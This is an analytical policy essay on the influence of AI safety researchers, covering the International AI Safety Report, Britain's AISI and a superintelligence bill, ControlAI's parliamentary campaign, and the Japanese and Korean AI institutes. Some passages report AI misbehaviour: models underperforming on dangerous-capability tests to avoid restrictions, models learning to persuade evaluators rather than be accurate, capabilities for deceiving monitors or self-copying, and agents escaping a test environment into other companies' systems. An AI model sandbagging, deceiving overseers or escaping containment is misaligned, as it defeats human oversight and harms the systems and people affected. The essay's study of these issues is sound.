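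The report had 31 other writers below them, four of whom work at organisations with clear EA ties: two at Forethought, a research group that William MacAskill helped to found, one at Epoch AI and one at GovAI. Four is an undercount, because the list gives only current affiliations and describes Clare as "independent". The informal reviewers include Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. Anyone who wanted to portray the report as an EA project could have found these connections in a few minutes.

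They would have had to ignore most of the other contributors. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote for both editions, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Both are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology and that talk of superintelligence misleads policymakers. The economist Daron Acemoglu, another senior adviser, expects AI to add little to growth in the next decade. Many contributors have no position in these debates. One of them, a doctoral student who works on language and computation, helped write the section on current capabilities, according to the University of Cambridge's *MMLL PhD student contributes to International AI Safety Report 2026*.

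### How much space does loss of control get?

If safety researchers had taken over the report, it should focus mostly on loss of control, the risk most closely associated with them. As a rough check, the figures below show how many pages each edition gives to each risk, based on the tables of contents. They exclude the sections on open-weight models, which the second edition moved to another chapter.

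| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: fake content, manipulation, hacking, biological and chemical weapons | 26 | 26 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 |
| Effects on jobs | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | – | 7 |
| Bias | 8 | – |
| Environment | 11 | – |
| Privacy and copyright | 10 | – |
| Concentration of research and market power | 9 | – |
| Total | 87 | 51 |

The 2025 edition gave slightly more space to the environment than to loss of control, so it was clearly not mainly about runaway AI. In 2026 loss of control got fewer pages, but its share rose from about a ninth to about a sixth because other subjects had been dropped. Misuse grew from under a third to half. It includes present harms such as fraud and non-consensual sexual images, so the 2026 edition is not only about future risks. But that edition has no section on discrimination, which the EU code's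 drafters had also dropped from their mandatory list.

Bengio and colleagues say that they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating a new scientific panel at the UN. That panel does cover the missing subjects. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists human rights, the environment and child safety among its topics. Still, the narrower scope made the report more like what safety researchers would have written on their own. Several writers who specialised in the omitted subjects left the team, including Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms for bias, and Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy language models use.

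The treatment of loss of control also became more detailed. In 2025 Bengio called it a hypothetical future scenario and reported a broad consensus that current systems could not cause it. The second edition kept that judgement but set out three conditions that would have to hold together:

- The system must have the capability to undermine human control, for example by deceiving the people who monitor it or copying itself to other computers.
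- It must have a propensity to use that capability, either because someone tells it to or because it has acquired goals its developers did not intend.
- People must deploy it where it can do serious damage, such as in a power grid or with access to cloud computing.

The longest part is about capability. The writers describe models that scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A shorter part explains how a system could acquire goals its developers did not intend. A developer may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made models better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, without making the models more accurate. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and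 when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where it had been.

These are standard examples in the safety field, but the report's conclusions are cautious. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find loss of control implausible while others take human extinction seriously, and they say the evidence is insufficient to settle the question. If anything, they were too cautious. They considered evidence only up to December 2025 and described escape and evasion mostly as behaviour seen in laboratories. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems, which was much less serious than a permanent loss of control but went beyond a laboratory demonstration.

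### Why did the United States drop out?

The first edition, published on 29 January 2025, listed an American panel member, Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. Trump had taken office nine days earlier, so the American backing came from the Biden administration. The new administration did not withdraw at once. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of panel members still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), the update published that November, does not list her among the panel members credited as authors. By February 2026 the panel had nominees from 29 countries, not including the United States.

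Bengio said that the US government had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to endorse the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision, so it is unknown whether officials disliked something in the text or just did not want to join an international project. The second explanation would fit the government's other decisions. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit, and in January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

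EA played no visible part in the administration's decision to keep its name off the report. The decision came seven months before the administration's campaign against EA, whose participants openly named EA as their target. But by October 2025, David Sacks was already accusing Anthropic of frightening governments into regulation. An administration that held this view had reason to keep its name off a report with a section on loss of control, whoever wrote it. An official may also have objected to some of the listed contributors, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

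### Where governments have used it

Much of the report's official publicity was planned from the start. Under the panel's terms, members are to promote the findings in their own countries, and several have. *2026 International AI Safety Report published* is a press release from DFKI, the German institute whose chief executive is Germany's nominee to the panel. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page summarises the findings and names the Australians who contributed. The British government, which commissioned the report, also publicised it when its science ministry, DSIT, sent the first edition to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee that scrutinises the ministry.

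The report has been on the programme of every major AI summit since Bletchley, but it doesn't seem to have set their direction. Bletchley hosted an "AI Safety Summit", Paris an "AI Action Summit" and Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". Governments kept receiving the report while their attention moved from safety to investment and access.

The second edition contains a small example of safety researchers' language reaching a minister. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, notes that the report highlights "practical approaches", including dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments. An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do this, then we will add these safeguards before releasing it". Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, promoted the term in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Vaishnaw may not have known or cared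 where the term came from, and repeating it in a foreword does not commit India to anything.

The expert panel that California governor Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 drew on the 2025 edition in its own report, and California then passed SB 53 along similar lines. This is a possible path from the International AI Safety Report to a binding law, but the two reports shared writers. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers, had already written for the 2025 edition, and the other, Scott Singer, wrote for the next one. Bengio and Privitera likewise worked on both the international report and the EU code. These people may have brought the same ideas to both the report and the later rules, in which case the rules would probably look the same if the report had never existed.

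Better evidence of influence would be an official who changed course and cited the report as the reason, or a draft rule that changed after its drafters read a particular finding. Cases of either kind are hard to find. The report may have had a slower effect by giving officials in many countries the same vocabulary and list of risks. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) argued, by comparison with climate change, that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step toward collective action. That is plausible, but governments have had a shared understanding of climate change for more than 30 years, and emissions rose in most of those years.

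### Bengio as a messenger

The report Bengio signs as chair is full of disagreements and gaps in the evidence, but he is more definite when he speaks for himself. He told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI agents had "escaped their individual containment" and launched coordinated cyberattacks, and that the companies had "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). A week earlier, he had told a news agency that humanity was "losing control" of AI (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

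A hostile reader could use the speeches to question the report's neutrality. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views, and the break-ins that summer, which gave him good reason to sound more alarmed, happened after the report was published. But he decides its scope and final wording, so his opinions matter.

His own EA ties have not hurt him much outside the United States. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and Open Philanthropy was among its first donors. The governments of Canada and Germany have since given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times.

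### Prestige or caution?

Supporters of this way of working can argue that it protects safety research from EA stigma. Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping to invent the methods behind modern AI, so opponents can't easily dismiss him as a philosopher without technical expertise. Governments asked for the report and chose the panel, and sceptics such as Kapoor helped to write it. China's nominee, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also put his name to it, which makes it harder to call the report an EA document.

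The objection is that the report escapes attack because it imposes no costs on companies and asks nothing of governments, so an opponent would gain little by discrediting it. Prestige alone clearly wouldn't protect it, since a government that wanted a laureate on the other side could cite Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S."

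Bengio's other work helps to separate the two explanations. In 2024 he and Hinton publicly supported SB 1047, but opponents still portrayed the bill as a doomers' project, and Newsom vetoed it. This supports the objection, because Bengio got a much rougher reception when he backed something with legal force. However, he also helped to draft the EU code, which had legal consequences for some of the same companies, and its opponents mostly made economic arguments. Caution about policy therefore can't be the whole reason that the report has avoided the EA label.

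The report's caution did not keep the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The US declined to back the report even though it made no recommendations, it had a famous chair, and American officials were invited to comment on the drafts.

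## Why did safety researchers gain a place in British government but no law?

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that placed almost no requirements on AI companies. It set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, such as banking and medicine. Ministers did not plan to give the principles legal force because they feared that early legislation would burden businesses. By November Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit, where the International AI Safety Report began, and opened a government institute to test the most capable models. Safety researchers have worked inside the government ever since, but Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

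### From white paper to institute

The white paper came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and ministers soon became more worried. In April they announced a £100 million taskforce, though its main purpose was to help Britain build and adopt large AI models. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". In June he chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, and by September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce.

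Safety researchers deserve some credit for this, since they had spent years developing the arguments that Hogarth brought into government. But Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, and the company heads he met had raised the same risks. A prime minister with less interest in technology might have left the white paper alone.

Some members of Parliament already wanted a law. In late August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* urged the government to introduce a tightly focused AI bill that autumn. Sunak created an institute instead. A week before the summit, he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. This was a fair point in 2023, when hardly anyone in government could test a frontier model, but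 it was also an argument for legislating once the institute had done its work.

The governments at Bletchley signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release, but the agreement was not binding. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, now AISI.

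### The people inside

Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board with the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Yarin Gal, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, became research director, and David Krueger helped set up the research programme. The taskforce also hired outside groups, including the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception.

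Two later recruits became especially influential. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to lead AISI's research. Earlier, at OpenAI, he, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed making AI systems safer by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. Jade Leung, who became AISI's chief technology officer, had helped found GovAI and then worked on governance at OpenAI. In 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister who had succeeded Sunak, made her his adviser on AI. Prime ministers of both parties relied on an institute she helped to run, despite her tie to EA through GovAI.

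But safety researchers do not control AISI. Henry de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors, and de Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street. The researchers' main advantage was that they understood how to test models, which few civil servants did. That probably mattered more than the British press criticism of their EA ties in autumn 2023.

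### What AISI can do

AISI cannot demand access to a model or delay its release, but when a company agrees to a test, AISI's staff get access, often before the public does. They try to make the model help with tasks such as hacking or producing a dangerous pathogen, look for ways around its safeguards, and tell the company and the government what they find. AISI also publishes research, gives away its testing software and funds work by outside scientists.

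This arrangement worked badly at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given AISI access to their models before release. A month later Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, asked the next government to name any developers that had refused. The committee accepted the approach of leaving regulation to existing bodies, but wanted ministers to be ready to legislate if that proved inadequate. Access then improved, and by the end of the year AISI and its American counterpart had tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

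AISI has also changed what companies do, at least in small ways. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how AISI's testers had broken through their safeguards and how the companies had fixed the weaknesses. Anthropic restructured part of its defences as a result. The companies chose which cases to describe, and strengthening safeguards was a much smaller burden for them than delaying a release would have been. Still, these are specific changes with a known cause, and no one can yet show the same for the EU code.

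In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in AISI's name with "Security". Ministers said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The announcement came days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, so it looked like a gesture to Washington. AISI's technical work changed less than the new name suggested. Bias had never been its main subject, and that summer it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund for research on keeping AI under human control.

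AISI also kept growing. It had about 30 technical researchers in spring 2024 and about 250 staff of all kinds in autumn 2025, though these figures are not directly comparable. Its recent budget is harder to work out. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. AISI will presumably get only part of this.

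### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and it listed no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers, but the bill never appeared.

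Growth policy best explains the early delay. Starmer's main promise was to grow the economy, and he repeatedly said that this would rely partly on AI (Ball, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026). In January 2025 he adopted an AI action plan by Matt Clifford, who had also worked for Sunak. The plan recommended continued support for AISI, so a government that put growth first could easily keep the institute. A law would have been harder to present as good for investment.

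Donald Trump's return to office gave ministers a further reason to wait. They had meant to publish the bill before Christmas, but in February 2025 Labour sources told The Guardian that it would not appear before the summer, as the government tried to align itself with the new administration. Britain was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs, and later over a technology partnership. But the King's Speech had left the bill out almost four months before Trump won the election, so American pressure cannot have caused the first delay.

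Copyright made the bill harder to write. By June 2025 Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also settle whether AI companies could train models on books, music and pictures without permission. Ministers and the House of Lords had already fought over that question for a long time. Combining it with safety meant a few requirements for the largest developers had to wait until the creative industries and technology companies reached a settlement.

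Ministers also worried about upsetting the companies. Kyle had said that governments should deal with the biggest technology companies as they deal with other states. A member of the Lords objected in a November 2024 debate that this put private companies on an equal footing with elected governments (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

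By December 2026, the fear of losing access to AI models had become the government's main public argument against a law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. He said Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it passed a law. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

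The first of these worries has some basis. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain has fewer than 70 million, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code rather than give up that market, and California passed SB 53 without waiting for anyone else. Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is clearly too strong. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

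The worry about AISI is more awkward for safety researchers because they persuaded the government to build an institute that depends on the companies' goodwill, and officials now cite the need for that goodwill as a reason not to regulate the companies. A legal right of access would remove this dependence, but only if the companies stayed in Britain after Parliament created the right.

People with quite different concerns about AI have not got the law they want either, which suggests that EA's reputation is not the main obstacle. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised a "patchy and confused" legal landscape and said the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth. Its concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by automated decisions. In a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer who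 wanted a general AI law quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on technology and society, which called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

### ControlAI's campaign

The campaign group ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff openly tell politicians that AI could cause human extinction, then ask them to take a public position. This approach is the opposite of the quiet work that Luke Muehlhauser credits with most progress in AI policy.

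The most detailed account of ControlAI's campaign is an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author published on the EA Forum. In December 2024 ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, and about three of its staff began writing to members they had never met. If a member agreed to meet, the staff explained the risk and asked for a signature. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office, and had 125 supporters. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

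ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. They have sent politicians over 10,000 emails, but according to the evaluation, those emails led to only five to ten signatures. Talking to politicians in person evidently worked much better.

The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour supporter of the campaign, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale harm to human life or to disrupt critical infrastructure. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the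 Conservatives and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment.

### What do 125 signatures show?

Lgonza and the co-author call this one of the fastest and most resource-efficient advocacy campaigns they found in recent British politics. They compared it with eight others chosen for variety. The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on a draft. They disclose this conflict of interest and invite criticism. They also argue that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, so the evaluation is partly an appeal to donors.

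The comparison mixes voters who made pledges to one campaign, local councillors who signed up to another, and, for a third, members of parliamentary groups built up over 40 years. Counting only MPs is fairer. The table does this with the evaluation's own figures, on the assumption that half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs.

| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
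|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: binding rules for AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour: a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge: a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask: a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10–20 |

On this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. Its lead over Zero Hour in the evaluation comes from counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. Peers do not face voters, so signing is probably less politically risky for them.

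ControlAI had a harder subject than campaigns about climate change or Britain's membership of the EU. Those were familiar issues with large movements behind them, whereas few MPs had thought about superintelligence in 2024. Recruiting 46 of them from nothing is impressive, even if it is not a record. It also shows that a frank warning about extinction did not stop politicians from listening, although many people in AI policy had feared it would.

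ControlAI's success rate is less informative. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign went on to sign. But politicians who accept a meeting with an unknown group are probably more open to its message than those who ignore the email, so the rate cannot be applied to the rest of Parliament.

The statement that supporters signed is also milder than the campaign's aim. It correctly notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. It does commit signatories to the claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and then asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. A Labour MP could sign that without opposing party policy. The evaluation nevertheless rates the statement as a "high" demand on signatories.

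Signatures matter if they change what ministers do. The clearest success is the Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law, which Parliament passed as the Climate Change Act in 2008. The campaign had well over 100 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. Competition between the parties also helped. David Cameron, then the new Conservative leader, took up the demand for a climate law, and the Labour government did not want to look less green than he did. ControlAI has supporters in several parties, but no party leader with a chance of forming a government has taken up its cause.

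The companies concentrated on ministers instead. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI, in official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. In the science ministry, industry outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that may invest in Britain, and the count leaves out AISI's staff, who can advise ministers from inside the government. But the figures suggest ControlAI was persuading people who had little say over the bill.

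### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI in Britain. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Jacob Coxon happened to announce his resignation from Anthropic on the same day.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that ControlAI published the letter, whose signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter is better evidence of support than the earlier statement, because the Labour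 members who signed it were asking for something their government had not promised and did not want.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for Friday 13 November. On Fridays a single objection is often enough to stop a bill that lacks government support, so Sobel never had much chance of changing the law. MPs use this procedure mainly to get attention for an idea.

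At Labour's party conference that autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave his own reasons for not legislating. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

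Narayan's claim about copyright is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but the developer can avoid this by buying licences, and such infringement is unlikely to be a crime. Narayan's point about energy and data centres is stronger. Britain is an unlikely place to build the first superintelligence. But that fact is also a reason to doubt that Sobel's ban would achieve much on its own, and does nothing to protect Britons from systems built in California or China.

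Narayan was more open to new rules when he wrote to Byrne on 23 September. Narayan (2026) said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", though he did not name any.

### Ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened an inquiry in October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, where former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, followed by AISI and senior officials.

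On 18 November the committee published its report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too few controls on training, containment and internal use before release
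5. no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or stop the use of a model
8. weak safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, such as open weights
9. poor means of holding companies liable and compensating victims
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Most of the list could have come from a safety researcher. It includes internal use before release, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. The committee also recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights and an international convention. Seven of its 11 members are Labour MPs, so the recommendations were not an opposition attack on the government.

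The committee praised AISI but noted that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that a company discloses an incident, or that anyone acts when AISI and the company disagree about a risk. In response to the government's argument about growth, the committee argued that businesses and the public will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and that Britain could earn money by selling its expertise in testing. AISI's reputation makes the second claim plausible, but nobody knows how large that market would be.

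The government usually has two months to answer a committee's report, so its formal reply is due in January 2027. But Reynolds has in effect already rejected the fifth recommendation by opposing a legal duty to test models before release.

In October the government itself added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it, it could give AISI's work the legal backing it lacks. But a month later the committee still listed access to models as a gap, and when Burnham's office described the bill on 30 November, it mentioned data centres, IT providers and essential services but no power over AI developers. Sobel had tried to amend the same bill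 in March, and ControlAI's campaign may have helped get the clause added. The summer's break-ins by AI agents may also have helped, and the bill was a security bill already on its way through Parliament.

### Burnham and the G20

On 30 November Burnham read MPs parts of a letter he had received from AISI the day before. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

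Burnham then proposed four principles: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Byrne told him that these echoed the committee's report, and Burnham credited Sunak with founding AISI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

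The letter clearly shaped what Burnham said, since he quoted it at length, but he had other influences too. He had just spoken to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before had probably involved AI. He also told MPs that there were more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

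Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but promised no frontier AI law. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) places the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before then. The signatories of September's letter had wanted a ban on superintelligence and had also asked him to use the G20 presidency, so campaigners can claim that he took up a weaker version of their request.

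The United States and China would both have to agree to the compact, and G20 declarations are not binding. Burnham seems aware of the first problem, because he called his principles "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase". An agreement that Trump could sign would probably require less of American companies than the EU code already does.

### Insiders and campaigners

The government's own experts and the outside campaigners had very different results, so a single rating for "safety researchers in Britain" would hide most of what happened.

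| Level | Researchers in and around AISI | Outside campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Very high: posts in government and a direct line to prime ministers | High in Parliament, low among ministers |
| Text | High: the Bletchley declaration and Burnham's principles | Moderate: a bill, an amendment and a public letter, none adopted by the government |
| Force | None so far, with a possible change if the October clause passes | None |
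| Conduct | Modest: companies fixed safeguards that AISI had broken | None visible |

It is hard to assign credit for the committee's ten gaps, which draw on ideas from researchers, former company employees and campaigners. MPs who had met ControlAI may have been more willing to listen to the others. AISI gave ministers a way to take the danger seriously without passing a law, which may have made the campaigners' task harder.

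AISI's researchers could show ministers what a model was able to do, but as government staff they could hardly campaign for a bill that ministers did not want. ControlAI was free to campaign, but it had nothing that the government or the companies needed. Neither could punish a prime minister for breaking the manifesto promise. Voters might, but perhaps few choose a party because of AI, and a government that fears losing investment has a more immediate reason to delay a law.

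## How much influence do safety researchers have in Asia's AI institutes?

In December 2023 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, told his AI council to set up a counterpart to Britain's month-old AI institute. By February 2025 South Korea, Singapore, India and China had also announced bodies of their own. They differ widely. Japan's has about 30 staff and mostly writes guides for companies, while China's began with no staff of its own. Only South Korea's works under a law with special duties for very large models.

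### Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five other public bodies, so it is more of a coordinating office than a laboratory. Its director, Akiko Murakami, worked at IBM for two decades and is still group chief data officer at Sompo, an insurer.

The publications listed by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) include guides to managing data quality, appointing a chief AI officer and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The institute also has working groups on healthcare and robotics. Little of this work concerns catastrophic risk, though it may be useful to a hospital buying a diagnostic tool.

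The government is not satisfied with the institute either. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the institute, Japan's Cabinet Office admitted that the institute had too few people and too little money to build evaluation tools or run its own tests. The institute gave other countries a dataset for making Japanese models safer, but a separate national laboratory had created the data. It also did not check models for hidden backdoors. It had 31 staff, some of whom also held posts elsewhere, and ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024.

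The next supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, and in December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff, as in Britain. The roadmap from Japan's Cabinet Office calls for only 100 by fiscal 2028. The governing party wants developers worldwide to submit their frontier models to the institute for testing before release. The planned tests cover deepfakes, copyright infringement, and help with making chemical and biological weapons. In October 2025 the institute agreed to share evaluation methods with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi the same day.

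Takaichi's reasons appear to be mainly domestic. She ordered the expansion along with wider use of AI by officials, a Japanese model for robots and more than ¥1 trillion of public investment. In the national AI plan, the Cabinet Office (2026) set the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and treated trustworthy AI as a way to achieve it.

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, companies are to cooperate with government policy, but the act sets no fines. Article 16 allows the government to investigate harmful uses of AI and then offer guidance. The institute is to help with the technical side of such inquiries, for example into deepfakes and discrimination in hiring, but JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* notes that it is not a regulator and issues no fines or approvals. Official advice may influence a Japanese company much more than a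 developer in California.

### South Korea

South Korea has gone further in law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials considered its duties for frontier AI a world first. The EU's and California's duties began earlier, so South Korea was first only among countries.

The duties apply to "high-performance" AI. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), this means systems trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their operators may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report what they have done. President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53 also use 10^26. Korean officials probably took the number from the American debate, in which safety researchers had argued for rules based on computing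 power.

The Act sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as hiring and medicine. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall into both categories and that the similar terms add to the confusion. Penalties are much smaller than the EU's. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year.

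The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 at a state electronics research institute. Its head, Kim Myuhng Joo, had been a professor of information security. Article 12 of the Act gives the institute a legal basis, which Britain's institute still lacks. The Korean institute studies risks, develops tests and helps to apply the duties for high-performance AI, but the ministry enforces them.

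The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects to the threshold because computing power is a poor predictor of risk. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) proposes dropping the threshold and authorising the institute to test models already in use and publish the results. This would give the institute's researchers a bigger role, though only after a model's release, when it may be too late to prevent some of the harms they worry about.

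The law is also an industrial policy, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes as combining promotion of the industry with baseline duties on safety and transparency. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* sets out the hierarchy of decree, ministerial notices and non-binding guidelines that contain the details of those duties. Finding out who persuaded the ministry to single out very large models, or whether any company has changed its testing as a result, would take research in Korean.

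### Singapore

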